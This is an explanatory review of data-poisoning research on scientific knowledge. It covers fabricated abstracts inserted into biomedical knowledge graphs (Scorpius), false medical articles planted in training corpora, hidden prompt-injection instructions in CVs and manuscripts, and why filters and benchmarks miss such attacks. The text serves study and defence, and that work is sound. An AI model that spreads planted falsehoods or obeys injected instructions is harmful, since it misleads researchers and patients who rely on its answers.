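# Poisoning scientific knowledge: how false papers and data change what language models say about research

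## How language models come to state research facts, and where false text gets in

A language model is a computer program that produces text. People increasingly ask language models research questions, such as which drug treats a disease or what a trial found. Because the answers derive from other text, someone can try to change them by placing false or manipulated material where an AI system will learn from it or look it up. This is called data poisoning. In science, the material may be a fabricated paper or a table of made-up measurements, and the result is a false statement about research that reads as fluently as a true one. Experiments have tested attacks ranging from a single fake abstract in a drug database to falsified datasets that automated research systems download and analyse.

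### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers build a language model by running a very large body of text (a corpus) through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts each next piece of text from what came before. The pieces are tokens, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. *PretrainRL* (2026), a paper on factual errors in language models, gives the objective in its usual form. For texts x made up of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

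$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{i}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i};\theta)$$

Here P is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and E is the average over the corpus. −log P is near zero when P is close to 1 and grows without limit as P approaches zero, and nothing in the formula measures whether the text is true.

In a hypothetical corpus, 100 documents each contain the sentence "drug A treats migraine". Training pushes the probability of "migraine" after "drug A treats" towards 1. Then someone adds 50 documents that each contain the sentence "drug A treats gout". If the model gives "gout" the probability p and "migraine" the probability 1 − p, the loss over the 150 sentences is −50 log p − 100 log(1 − p). This is smallest at p = 50/150, so a model that fitted the text perfectly would write "gout" one time in three.

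Real models also generalise across wordings and contexts, but how often a fact appears in the training text still matters a good deal. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) points out that models learn from raw text rather than curated databases of facts, so they encode common facts strongly and rare ones weakly. The relation is loose, however. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through training and found that models forgot some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times (5.2%) and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer (8%). Obscure subjects, which are common in research, are probably easier targets because few true sentences compete with the false ones.

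Training stops at some date, so many systems add retrieval to draw on newer material, or on more specialised material. When a user asks a question, software searches a document collection or the web and copies the best matches into the text that the model will continue. The model still works by prediction, so a retrieved passage stating that drug A treats gout makes "gout" more likely to appear in the answer, even if the training text never linked the two. The passage competes with a handful of other passages instead of a whole corpus.

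### Five ways in

The US standards agency, NIST (2025), separates control over training data from control over "resources", meaning the documents and web pages that a model will take in while in use. For scientific knowledge the openings are these:

- A database built from papers. Software goes through abstracts in bulk and extracts links such as "drug A treats disease B" into a knowledge graph, a database of links between things. A false abstract turns into a link, and a researcher who queries the graph may never look at the prose behind it.
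- The training data. NIST observes that in most cases no single organisation controls all the data behind a large model. Deleting a false document afterwards does not take its influence out of the weights. For that, developers must retrain the model or use approximate methods of "unlearning".
- The live web. A chatbot with a search tool can pick up a page soon after someone publishes it. Bixonimania, an invented disease, reached chatbots from the open web.
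- A file the user supplies. Someone uploads a paper and asks for a summary, with no idea that the paper is fraudulent. The model has the false text directly in front of it, and the search step, with whatever filtering it does, never takes place.
- A dataset an agent downloads. A research agent is an AI system that searches, downloads data, analyses it and writes up a conclusion with little human input. Here the false material can consist entirely of numbers. A correct analysis of them yields the false claim, so there may be no false sentence for anyone to catch beforehand.

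One fake paper can reach models by several of these routes, one after another. A search tool may find it within days, an extraction program may later add it to a knowledge graph, and the next generation of models may be trained on it.

### Hallucination and prompt injection

Many false answers are hallucinations, plausible statements that no source supplied. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to statistics and to grading. A model will make some errors when its training text gives no way to tell correct statements from incorrect ones, and guessing raises its score on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Investigators who find poisoned documents can remove them and warn others, but a hallucination has no source document to remove. If someone publishes a hallucinated claim, it becomes a false document that later models may learn from.

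Prompt injection works by placing commands in the text a model reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. This can work because a model doesn't receive data and instructions separately, but predicts the next token from a single run of text. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports 18 manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, with concealed instructions to AI reviewers. A filter that looks for such instructions won't find any in a fabricated abstract, which contains ordinary assertions and affects the model's answer in the same way a genuine abstract would.

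Definitions of "poisoning" vary. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) use the term only for attacks on training. NIST classifies false documents in a retrieval database as indirect prompt injection, along with hidden commands. For scientific text, a definition that covers both training and retrieval is more practical, because the same fake paper can affect a model's answers at either stage.

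Much of the poisoning literature also deals with triggers, which are planted words or phrases that switch on a model's altered behaviour. False facts usually don't need a trigger. In ScienceAlert's example, a model trained on a batch of web pages claiming that lettuce cures cancer may repeat the claim to anyone who asks about cancer treatment.

### Why a paper's standing does not carry over

Researchers have conventions for marking how much to trust a text. A preprint is a paper posted online before a journal has assessed it. In peer review, a journal asks other specialists to look for errors in a paper and advise on whether to publish it, but they seldom repeat the work. A citation is a reference from one paper to another. Many citations show that other researchers noticed a paper, but they don't establish that it is right. A retraction is a formal notice withdrawing a published paper, usually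 for serious error or misconduct, although copies elsewhere may not include the notice.

Most information about a finding's source sits outside the sentences that state the finding, in a journal's name or a banner on a web page. Standard training handles "drug A treats gout" the same way wherever it comes from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) identifies this as a problem and tests a remedy, putting the source's web address in front of each document for the first 90% of training. Models learned more efficiently from the same data, but this doesn't show whether they would also resist false claims better.

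Even when a training document displays its credentials, they can have little effect on whether a model adopts its claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents supporting false claims and varied the people and institutions named in them. The model adopted the claims to the same degree whether the names were well known and real, fictional but believable, or absent. Replacing technical language with everyday wording made the model adopt the claims less on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

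When a model retrieves text, the source's name can appear beside the claim, and it has some influence on the answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, places and organisations. Most models favoured the version attributed to a government body or newspaper over one from an individual or a social media account. But when the social media table appeared twice under the same account name, every model switched to it. Repetition moved the answer probabilities by about 30 percentage points on average. Naming two agreeing accounts above a single table is better evidence than repeating one account's table, but it moved them by only about 6. Extra training of one small model removed up to 79% of the repetition effect. The models answered multiple-choice questions without step-by-step reasoning, so the figures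 may not transfer to a modern chatbot. Still, this kind of repetition is common in science, where press releases and blog posts repeat a single preprint many times.

A model can also rate sources correctly and still copy from the bad ones. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models a single untrustworthy document, such as fan fiction, along with irrelevant filler and an instruction to answer "I don't know" if nothing reliable was available. All the models could state which kinds of source are better, but every one failed more than 35% of the time, and most failed nearly always. Models that write out intermediate reasoning did best. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

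Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found the same gap with statistics. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some threads, the dissenting source backed its figure with an impossible result, such as a margin of error dozens of times too narrow for the sample size. When asked to review that claim alone, all six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time, though they did far worse on a subtler error, an unattainably small p-value. In the full thread, the impossible statistics had about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did. A checklist naming the exact errors to look for did not fix this, and Pradhan and Goley conclude that it produced blanket scepticism. Their results show, however, that it was somewhat selective for some models. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following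 the dissenter, the checklist cut the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.39, but it also cut the influence of valid ones by 0.18.

### Reading doses and success rates

The dose in a poisoning experiment is the amount of false material, which researchers report either as a number of documents or as a share of all the data. A small share of the data can be a large share of what it contains on one topic. If the corpus in the invented case above has 10 million documents, the 50 false ones are 0.0005% of it but a third of everything it contains about drug A. A small share can also be a large number of documents. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, cite an experiment in which medical misinformation in 0.001% of training tokens made harmful output more likely. NIST mentions 11 trillion tokens as a suitable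 training corpus for one very large model. At that size, 0.001% is 110 million tokens, or 220,000 documents of 500 tokens each. If a corpus grows tenfold while the number of false documents stays the same, their share falls to a tenth, but only experiments can show whether their effect falls too.

Researchers usually measure an attack's effect by the attack success rate, which is how often the model does what the attacker intended. The meaning of this rate depends on what they count as success, since mentioning gout in passing is a weaker result than recommending drug A for it. Fendley and colleagues list two other measures, clean performance (how well the altered model does on everything else) and efficiency (how much effect the attacker gets for the amount of data altered).

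In the same invented case, testers ask three versions of the model 200 questions about drug A. The first is the original model, and the second was trained further on the 50 false documents. The third is a matched control, which was given the same extra training but with 50 documents that correctly report that drug A did nothing for gout.

| Version of the model (all figures invented) | Answers recommending drug A for gout, out of 200 | Rate |
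|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2% |
| Matched control, 50 true documents added | 10 | 5% |
| Poisoned, 50 false documents added | 60 | 30% |

The attack success rate is 30%. The wrong answer is 15 times as frequent as in the original, a relative rise of 1,400%, or 28 percentage points. But the control also rose by 3 points with no false document in it, perhaps because the two names now occurred together more often, which leaves 25 points for the falsehood itself. Without the control, a reader would attribute the whole change to the false claim. In Pradhan and Goley's work, the threads with valid statistics served as the control, since they showed how much influence any respectable-looking number would have had.

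Relative rises are easy to misread because they leave out the starting level. The rate of wrong answers triples whether it goes from 0.1% to 0.3% or from 30% to 90%.

Clean performance can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a poisoned model look unharmed. Developers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for scoring models. If one question in a thousand concerns drug A, the poisoned model's score falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, which is easily mistaken for random variation. A direct probe, a question about the altered fact itself, would expose the change, but only if the tester already knew which fact to ask about.

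## The Scorpius experiment: one fabricated abstract among 3.8 million papers

Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), tested whether a single fake abstract could change how a medical database ranks drugs for a disease. Their program, Scorpius, used a language model to write the abstract. The database was a knowledge graph that software had extracted from 3,818,528 real abstracts, and they measured success by a drug's place in the ranking. No chatbot read the abstract. The work appeared as a preprint in November 2023 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the following year.

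Researchers use such lists for drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. *Potential Target Discovery and Drug Repurposing for Coronaviruses*, for example, describes a graph built from coronavirus papers and six scoring methods for proposing drugs from it. A high rank can influence which drugs a laboratory tests, though it doesn't make a drug available to patients.

### From sentences to a ranking

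The graph consists of triples such as (drug A, treats, gout). Yang and colleagues produced them by following a method called GNBR ("global network of biomedical relationships"). A program marks the names of drugs, genes and diseases in each abstract. A grammar parser then finds the shortest chain of words connecting two names in the same sentence. GNBR uses a table, partly made by hand, to assign these chains to types of relation, such as treatment. If sentences about the same pair point to different types, GNBR keeps the most common one. The finished graph had 59,927 nodes: 16,468 drugs, 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes.

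This method helps an attacker in two ways. It processes each sentence separately, so it ignores the size of the trial and the name of the journal. It also discards most of the information about how often a claim is repeated. If 500 papers state that a drug treats a disease, they produce one link, the same as a single paper about another pair. In the invented corpus of the previous section, 50 false sentences about drug A competed with 100 true ones. Here, sentences compete only over the type of relation between the same two things, so a false sentence about a pair that no paper has linked before has no competition.

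The next step is link prediction, which gives every possible triple a plausibility score, including triples that no paper states. Each node and each type of relation gets a vector, which is a list of numbers. DistMult, the simplest of the three scoring methods in the study, multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the products:

$$s(u,r,v)=\sum_{k=1}^{d}u_k\,r_k\,v_k$$

Here u is the drug's vector, r the relation's and v the disease's, each with d numbers. Training adjusts the vectors to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average, over the triples in the graph:

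$$-\log\frac{e^{s(u,r,v)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{s(u',r,v)}}-\log\frac{e^{s(u,r,v)}}{\sum_{v'}e^{s(u,r,v')}}$$

The first term is small when the drug in the triple scores higher than the other nodes for that disease, and the second is small when the disease scores higher than the other nodes for that drug. To rank treatments for gout, the software scores the triple formed by each drug, "treats" and "gout", then sorts the results.

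The other two methods differ mainly in how they calculate the score. ComplEx uses complex numbers, which lets it distinguish "u acts on v" from "v acts on u". ConvE passes two of the vectors through a small neural network before comparing the result with the third.

### Why one link can move a ranking

In a small invented example of the effect, each vector has two numbers, and "treats" is (1, 1), so it drops out of the arithmetic. Gout starts at (1.0, 0.2). A fake abstract adds the link "drug A treats gout", and training has to raise drug A's score. If only gout's vector can change, the most direct way is to add some multiple of drug A's vector to it. Adding drug A's vector once moves gout to (1.2, 1.2).

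| Drug (all figures invented) | Vector | Score for gout before | Score for gout after |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1.0, 0.1) | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| C | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| A | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.40 | 1.44 |

Drug A goes from last to first, although nothing about B or C has changed. Real training moves all the vectors in many small steps, and the existing links limit the new link's effect. If gout had hundreds of links, its vector would barely shift. But the average node in Yang and colleagues' graph had only about ten, so one more has a substantial influence on a typical vector. The fake abstract's effect on one disease depends little on its share of the collection, which is less than 0.00003%.

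### The results, stage by stage

Before testing the full attack, Yang and colleagues checked the scoring and extraction steps separately. To test scoring, they wrote one false link directly into the graph. To test extraction, they took real abstracts, swapped in the names of a drug and a disease that the graph didn't connect, and checked whether the software would connect them. Finally, they ran the full attack with abstracts that Scorpius had written.

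| What they added | Result | Defence in place |
|---|---|---|
| One link, directly into the graph | 64.3% of drugs in the top ten for the target disease (1.9% before), and 48.2% in first place (0.3% before) | None |
| One real abstract with the names swapped | At least 30% of 2,000 unlinked pairs connected | None |
| The same, with 60% of the words replaced at random | At least 20% connected | None |
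| One abstract written by Scorpius | 71.3% of drug–disease pairs moved from the top 1,000 to the top ten | Level not stated in the paper's main text |

All three scoring methods were vulnerable, but ConvE was the least vulnerable. Yang and colleagues explain that a single new link has less effect on ConvE because its nodes and links share most of their parameters.

All four extraction methods tested, one specialised for biomedicine and three general, still drew the false link from at least a fifth of the abstracts when 60% of the words had been replaced at random. A human reader would see at once that something was wrong with such texts.

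For the full attack, Scorpius chose a link to plant, had ChatGPT write an abstract around it, and had a second model, trained on biomedical writing, revise the text. The link could be indirect, since connecting the drug to a related gene, for instance, can also shift the vectors in the drug's favour. The revised abstracts raised the rankings more than ChatGPT's unrevised ones did, and nearly as much as adding the link directly to the graph.

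The drugs counted in the 71.3% started in the top 1,000, so they were already among the best-placed 6% of the 16,468. The wording doesn't make clear whether the percentage is a share of all the pairs tested or only of those that started in the top 1,000. It is also higher than the 64.3% for a directly inserted link, even though Yang and colleagues treat direct insertion as the upper limit of what an abstract can achieve. The two tests evidently differed in more than the method of delivery. The directly inserted link always joined the drug to the disease, whereas Scorpius could pick whichever nearby link worked best. The higher percentage is therefore not evidence that text works better than direct access.

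Promoting a drug for every disease at once was harder. Yang and colleagues ranked drugs with PageRank, which scores a node as more important when important nodes link to it. When they inserted links directly, the drugs kept rising in the ranking until about the tenth link. A single Scorpius abstract raised a drug less than a single inserted link did, and the gap was wider than when they targeted one disease.

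### Filtering out implausible links

The main defence in the study examines the extracted link and ignores the prose. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues describe how it works. For every link in the graph, the software draws one random triple that the graph doesn't contain. It fits one bell curve to the plausibility scores of the real links and another to those of the random triples, and finds the point b, between the two averages, where the curves cross. A link whose standardised score is x then receives a trust value between 0 and 1:

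$$t=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-b)}}$$

The filter discards links whose value does not exceed a threshold, which the preprint sets at 0.3 for low defence, 0.5 for medium and 0.7 for high. Solving the formula for x puts the cutoff score about 0.85 standard deviations below b for low defence, at b for medium and about 0.85 above b for high.

One Scorpius abstract still raised drugs' rankings substantially at the low and medium settings, and less at the high setting. The statistical evidence for a rise was strongest at the low setting, so the 71.3% figure probably comes from that setting.

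However, the high setting also discarded many real links, which made the graph less useful for ranking. This is hard to avoid because the filter measures how well a link fits the rest of the graph, so it can accept a false claim that resembles known pharmacology and may reject a true but surprising finding. People search these graphs partly for surprising treatments, so a strict filter removes some of what they are looking for. Milder pruning does occur in practice. *KRDQN*, a paper on predicting drug side effects, describes removing low-confidence links from a graph before training on it.

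Scorpius also had unusually good information for an attacker, since it could use the graph, the scoring method and the filter's decisions to choose its links. A stricter filter probably helped by leaving fewer effective links to choose from. A real attacker might have to guess all three, although published graphs and standard scoring methods would make that easier.

Yang and colleagues also tried a defence based on the text itself. They asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, to screen out harmful papers, but 78.2% of the fake abstracts passed even on a strict setting. That figure is a poor guide to how well such screening would work now. Current models might catch more of the fakes, particularly if they could look up whether the trial existed, but an attacker could also use a newer model, because Yang and colleagues designed Scorpius to work with different language models.

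### What made the attack easier or harder

Rare drugs and new drugs were easier to promote than common ones. Yang and colleagues simulated new drugs by deleting all of a drug's existing links before the attack. Both results fit the arithmetic above, since a added link shifts a drug's vector more when the drug has few other links. The main test used the 80 drugs that occur most often in Medline, the database that supplied the abstracts, and paired each with five randomly chosen diseases, so its results may understate the risk for obscure drugs.

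Larger and more varied graphs were harder to poison. Yang and colleagues tested graphs of 20,000 to 60,000 nodes, then added links from another medical graph, PrimeKG, to reach 120,000 nodes of ten types. Even in this largest graph, one fabricated abstract clearly raised the rankings at the low filter setting.

Some graphs in use are far bigger than the main Scorpius graph. *KGML-xDTD*, a paper on predicting drug treatments, uses one with about 6.4 million nodes, more than a hundred times as many, and 39.3 million links from 70 sources. But each link touches two nodes, so the average node has about 12 links, close to the ten in the Scorpius graph. If having more links protects a node, a typical disease in the larger graph may be no harder to manipulate, though drawing on many kinds of sources could still help protect it.

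A graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than one built from journal articles. Yang and colleagues used a year of papers from bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, and cut the Medline graph down to the same 15,142 nodes. The preprint graph was more vulnerable at all three filter settings when the aim was to promote a drug for a single disease, but only at the low setting when the aim was to promote it for all diseases.

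The researchers attribute the difference to the higher quality of peer-reviewed papers. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the fake abstracts entered both collections without any review. It compares how two existing graphs respond to the same kind of intrusion. Matching the number of nodes doesn't guarantee the same number of links, and one year of preprints may simply have produced a sparser graph. Peer review could well also keep fake papers out, but this test did not measure that.

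### What the experiment leaves out

Yang and colleagues added the abstracts to their own copy of the data, so Scorpius never had to get a paper accepted. It wrote only abstracts, and a journal would also require methods and results. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), a paper on a different way of poisoning AI systems, identifies two practical obstacles: the fake text needs particular wording for the software to pick it up, and preprint servers have become stricter.

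Poor papers do reach real graphs, though. Predatory journals charge authors and do little or no real reviewing. *Predatory Medicine* (2022) counted entries from these journals in four graphs linked to the US National Institutes of Health. In the largest, SemMed, they accounted for 164,324 of about 44 million rows, or 0.37%. The count shows that weak or absent review had not kept papers out of the graph, although few of these papers may be fraudulent, and a published paper is not the same as a planted one.

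The evidence that people would miss the fakes also has a weakness. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues based this claim on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log P (from the training formula in the previous section) over the text's tokens, so a lower value means a more predictable text. Scorpius's abstracts had lower perplexity than ChatGPT's, but partly because Scorpius wrote several drafts of each abstract and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. Low perplexity also doesn't rule out a medically absurd claim.

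The 2024 version adds a test in which human evaluators could not easily distinguish the fakes from abstracts that people had written. This is better evidence, but judging whether a text looks human is different from deciding whether to believe it. A pharmacologist considering an unexpected treatment would probably want to see the trial.

The experiment also doesn't test what scientists do with the ranking. A scientist who sees an unfamiliar drug near the top can check the evidence for it, and some systems make this easy. The coronavirus study included a way to trace suggestions back to their evidence, and *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility*, an article on AI in drug repurposing, lists such tracing among the advantages of knowledge graphs. A scientist who traced a direct link planted by Scorpius would find only one abstract supporting it.

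Software could therefore flag links that rest on a single paper, which neither of Yang and colleagues' defences does. It would also flag genuine new findings, since they start with one paper too, but flagging a finding does less damage than deleting it. An indirect link would be harder to trace, because the drug would rise in the list without any paper stating that it treats the disease.

### Later attacks and defences

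No one seems to have published a replication of Scorpius. Later studies have tested other attacks on knowledge graphs, and several of these studies involve graphs that language models build or use.

Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, in *When Confidence Turns Against You*, studied eight scoring methods on five graphs. They corrupted a small percentage of the links, chosen using plausibility scores, and reduced the overall accuracy of the predictions. Sabotaging a whole graph this way takes far more changes than promoting one drug. They also point out that developers usually train and test these methods as if the graph contained no errors. Good test results may then hide that a method has learned false links, which is the problem with clean performance described in the previous section.

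In GraphRAG, a newer approach, a language model replaces GNBR's parser and table. It turns documents into a graph, and another step selects material from the graph to answer a user's question. A language model can recognise a claim in many more wordings than a fixed table can, but the extraction can still be manipulated. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that changing only a few words of the source text could significantly alter the resulting graph.

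In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) wrote false entries directly into a working graph of about 42 million nodes describing software code, then tested what happened when AI agents queried it. At a moderate level of attacker skill, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted fabricated security claims in all 269 valid trials when the question directed them to the relevant entries. With open-ended questions, acceptance fell to between 3% and 55%. The graph's size offered no protection when questions were directed. An agent that looks up one entry receives whatever that entry contains, whereas a DistMult score also depends on the surrounding links.

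Their results for defences were mixed. Making the graph read-only stopped direct tampering, but a fake paper would still get in through the normal process of updating the graph. Adding warnings to the models' standing instructions had no effect. Letting the agents compare the graph with other sources cut acceptance from 100% to between 0% and 25%, depending on the model.

Other proposed defences fit the Scorpius problem less closely. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains scoring methods to tolerate small disturbances in the vectors. An attacker chooses a link for its effect, so tolerance of random noise may not protect against it. *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha) splits a complex question into steps and looks for inconsistencies at each step. This suits question-answering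 systems, but a ranked list of drugs has no such steps to inspect.

Comparing sources has the best results of these defences, but it depends on the sources being independent. Some developers use knowledge graphs to check chatbots' answers, and *Distributed Denial of Science* notes that those graphs come from the literature too. If the chatbot and the graph both draw on the same fake paper, the check will confirm the false claim.

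## Medical falsehoods in training data

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false articles in language models' training data and had people judge what the resulting models wrote. Scorpius, by contrast, changed a database, and no language model was trained on its fake abstracts. The team, led from New York University, found that models wrote more harmful medical text even when false articles made up only 0.001% of the training tokens. The usual medical benchmarks didn't reveal the change. As a defence, the team proposed checking a model's statements against a knowledge graph.

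### Where a model's medical text comes from

The experiment used The Pile, a popular public corpus for training language models that combines 22 collections, including research papers, books, emails, computer code and web pages. Alber and colleagues picked 60 medical concepts, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and searched the corpus for them. According to the technology news site TechSpot, they found more than 14 million mentions, in about 4.5% of all documents. Depression, stroke and blood pressure were among the most frequent concepts, and specific drug names were among the rarest.

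They then sorted the collections by whether an outsider could have slipped in false text when the data was gathered. They called 15 collections "stable" because someone moderates them or nobody can add to them, as with books from before 1919. The other seven were "vulnerable": Common Crawl (a vast copy of the open web), OpenWebText, GitHub, Stack Exchange, Hacker News, and two sets of video subtitles. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the unmoderated sources held 27.4% of the medical concept mentions, or about 3.8 million. Most of the rest were in PubMed Central and PubMed Abstracts, two collections of biomedical papers and abstracts.

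For fabricated research, 27.4% is probably an underestimate. Alber and colleagues count PubMed as stable because of peer review, but papers from predatory journals get into biomedical databases too. They also count arXiv as stable, although the moderation they describe screens for offensive language, unscientific content and plagiarism, and a well-written fake could pass all three checks. The percentage is a better estimate of what someone could do by posting on the open web. Goh and colleagues recommend training medical models on data with a larger share of human-moderated text, which would protect better against false web pages than against false papers.

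### Building the poisoned models

Alber and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to write articles that read like medical research but contradicted accepted practice. One was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, according to NYU Langone, the team's own medical centre. The team generated 5,000 articles for each concept it attacked and left other concepts alone for comparison. The articles averaged 600 tokens, and 50,000 of them cost less than $100.

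The team then trained seven models from scratch, each with 1.3 billion parameters (individual weights). One was trained on clean data. For the other six, the team replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens with false articles, testing both doses in each of the three medical fields. TechSpot wrongly describes these doses as shares of the information on the attacked topic. They were shares of all training text, which made them much larger. NYU Langone's summary implies that the team poisoned GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the team didn't poison any commercial model.

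In a second series, which included a larger model with 4 billion parameters, the team targeted only vaccines and lowered the amount of misinformation step by step. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the training figures and the average article length.

| Model | Training tokens | False share | False tokens | Equivalent in 600-token articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, one field attacked | 31.4 billion | 0.5% | 157 million | 260,000 |
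| 1.3 billion parameters, one field attacked | 31.4 billion | 1% | 314 million | 520,000 |
| 4 billion parameters, vaccines attacked | 104.7 billion | 0.001% | 1.05 million | 1,750 |

The two heavier doses needed more text than the team had written. If each field had 50,000 articles, a model at the 1% dose must have trained on each one about ten times. Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training, so these models show what heavy poisoning does rather than what an attacker could easily achieve. The 0.001% result doesn't have this problem, since the team had enough different articles for it. Alber and colleagues estimated that this attack would take 2,000 articles and cost $5.

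To test the models, the team gave them short openings, such as a concept's name followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let them continue for at least 30 tokens. People then judged whether each of hundreds of these passages could cause harm. Some of the vaccine openings contained the word "dangers" or "side effects", which could draw alarming text from a clean model too, so the useful figure is the difference between the poisoned and clean models' rates of harmful passages.

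### What the 4.8% means

At the higher poisoning rates, models wrote more harmful text about the targeted concepts. At 0.001%, the 4-billion-parameter model produced 4.8% more harmful content than its clean counterpart, as Artsi and colleagues report. Carew, in a short review for physicians, rounds the figure to 5% and adds a P value of 0.03836. Neither source gives the clean model's rate or specifies whether the rise is relative or in percentage points.

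The 4.8% rise is almost certainly in percentage points rather than relative, given the P value and the hundreds of passages the reviewers read. The P value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if the two models were equally harmful, and for a given gap it depends on how many passages people read. If the clean model's rate was 20% and the team used the same one-sided test as in its later experiments, a rise of 4.8 percentage points would give this P value with about 470 passages per model, while a relative rise of 4.8% would need about 11,000.

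The clean model's error rate is harder to determine. TechSpot reports that "over 7 percent" of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% dose. Subtracting 4.8 points would put the clean model's rate at a little over 2%, but TechSpot doesn't specify the model's size, so the two figures may come from models of different sizes.

A P value of 0.038 is also fairly weak evidence for the best-known number in the study. It accounts for random variation in the passages the models wrote, but not in their training. Two clean models trained on the same text from different random starting points would also differ somewhat in how often they wrote something harmful. Measuring that difference requires repeated training runs, but the team trained only one model per condition in the three-field series. There was also no matched control trained on accurate machine-written articles. Carew names another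 limitation, the use of a single training dataset. The direction of the result is believable because higher doses did more harm, but the study does not establish 0.001% as a threshold.

TechSpot reports that the models poisoned in one field also wrote more harmful text about medical subjects that nobody had attacked. When Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) wrote falsehoods directly into a model's weights, in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, the model's answers on related topics changed as well. One likely reason is that an article about one drug also mentions other drugs and diseases. Another is that thousands of articles playing down risks may teach a model a general way of writing about medicine. This spread is a drawback for an attacker who wants to change one fact quietly, because a tester who reads a broad sample of medical answers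 is more likely to notice something wrong.

### Why the benchmarks showed nothing

Alber and colleagues tested clean and poisoned models on five sets of medical questions and two general language tests. The medical sets were MedQA (1,273 questions from licensing exams), MedMCQA (4,183 from Indian entrance exams), PubMedQA (500 about research abstracts), and two medical parts of the broader MMLU test (272 and 265 questions). The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical sets.

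Few of these questions would have concerned the attacked concepts, and the scoring method probably mattered too. In a multiple-choice test, the software calculates the probability the model assigns to each listed option and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. In the harm test, the model wrote freely, with some randomness in the choice of each token. If poisoning raises the probability of a dangerous statement from 5% to 10%, the model will make that statement twice as often when writing freely. Its multiple-choice answer will stay the same, because another option is still more probable.

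PubMedQA is even less sensitive to poisoning, because it supplies the abstract that contains the answer. Small models also tend to do poorly on professional medical exams. A score near chance can barely fall, so part of the apparent resilience may reflect a lack of medical knowledge. With only 265 questions, chance can easily shift a score by three percentage points.

Goh and colleagues suggest using newer benchmarks that require a model to work through a realistic case, such as OpenAI's HealthBench. They argue that flawed logic is more likely to show in a long answer than in a multiple-choice one. Alber and colleagues' study gives this some support, since reviewers did detect the poisoning in free text, but those reviewers knew that the topics they were reading about were under attack. Goh and colleagues' article is a viewpoint and does not report testing these benchmarks on a poisoned model.

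### Three attempts at repair

The team tried three common ways of improving a model's answers after training. None of them significantly reduced the harmful output.

- Prompting: they put a sentence before every opening telling the model to follow evidence-based medicine and avoid harm.
- Retrieval: they searched 23.5 million PubMed abstracts for the one closest to each opening and placed it in front.
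- Further training: they trained a model on 16,407 medical questions with correct answers, going through the whole set ten times.

The first two tests used the 4-billion-parameter model with the 0.001% dose, where the whole effect was 4.8 percentage points and barely reached statistical significance. With the same number of passages, a repair that removed half of the effect would have given a P value of roughly 0.19, which is too high to distinguish it from chance. The retrieval test was also narrow, since its searches returned only nine different abstracts. The third test used a model with 0.1% false text, a hundred times the dose, which should have made an improvement easier to see. But the researchers had trained that model to answer questions and then tested it on unfinished sentences.

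These were also base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, so they treat a request to be careful as more text to continue. Alber and colleagues call the tests rudimentary and acknowledge that results may differ for models trained to follow instructions. TechSpot's statement that the methods "proved ineffective" is therefore too strong.

### Would it work on a commercial model?

After pretraining, commercial chatbots are trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested how much poisoning survives this stage. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing short passages that favoured one company over another, such as Pfizer over Moderna. The passages made up 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens. They then trained the models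 on ordinary chat and safety examples and measured how strongly each still favoured the promoted company. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million or more parameters kept less than 15%.

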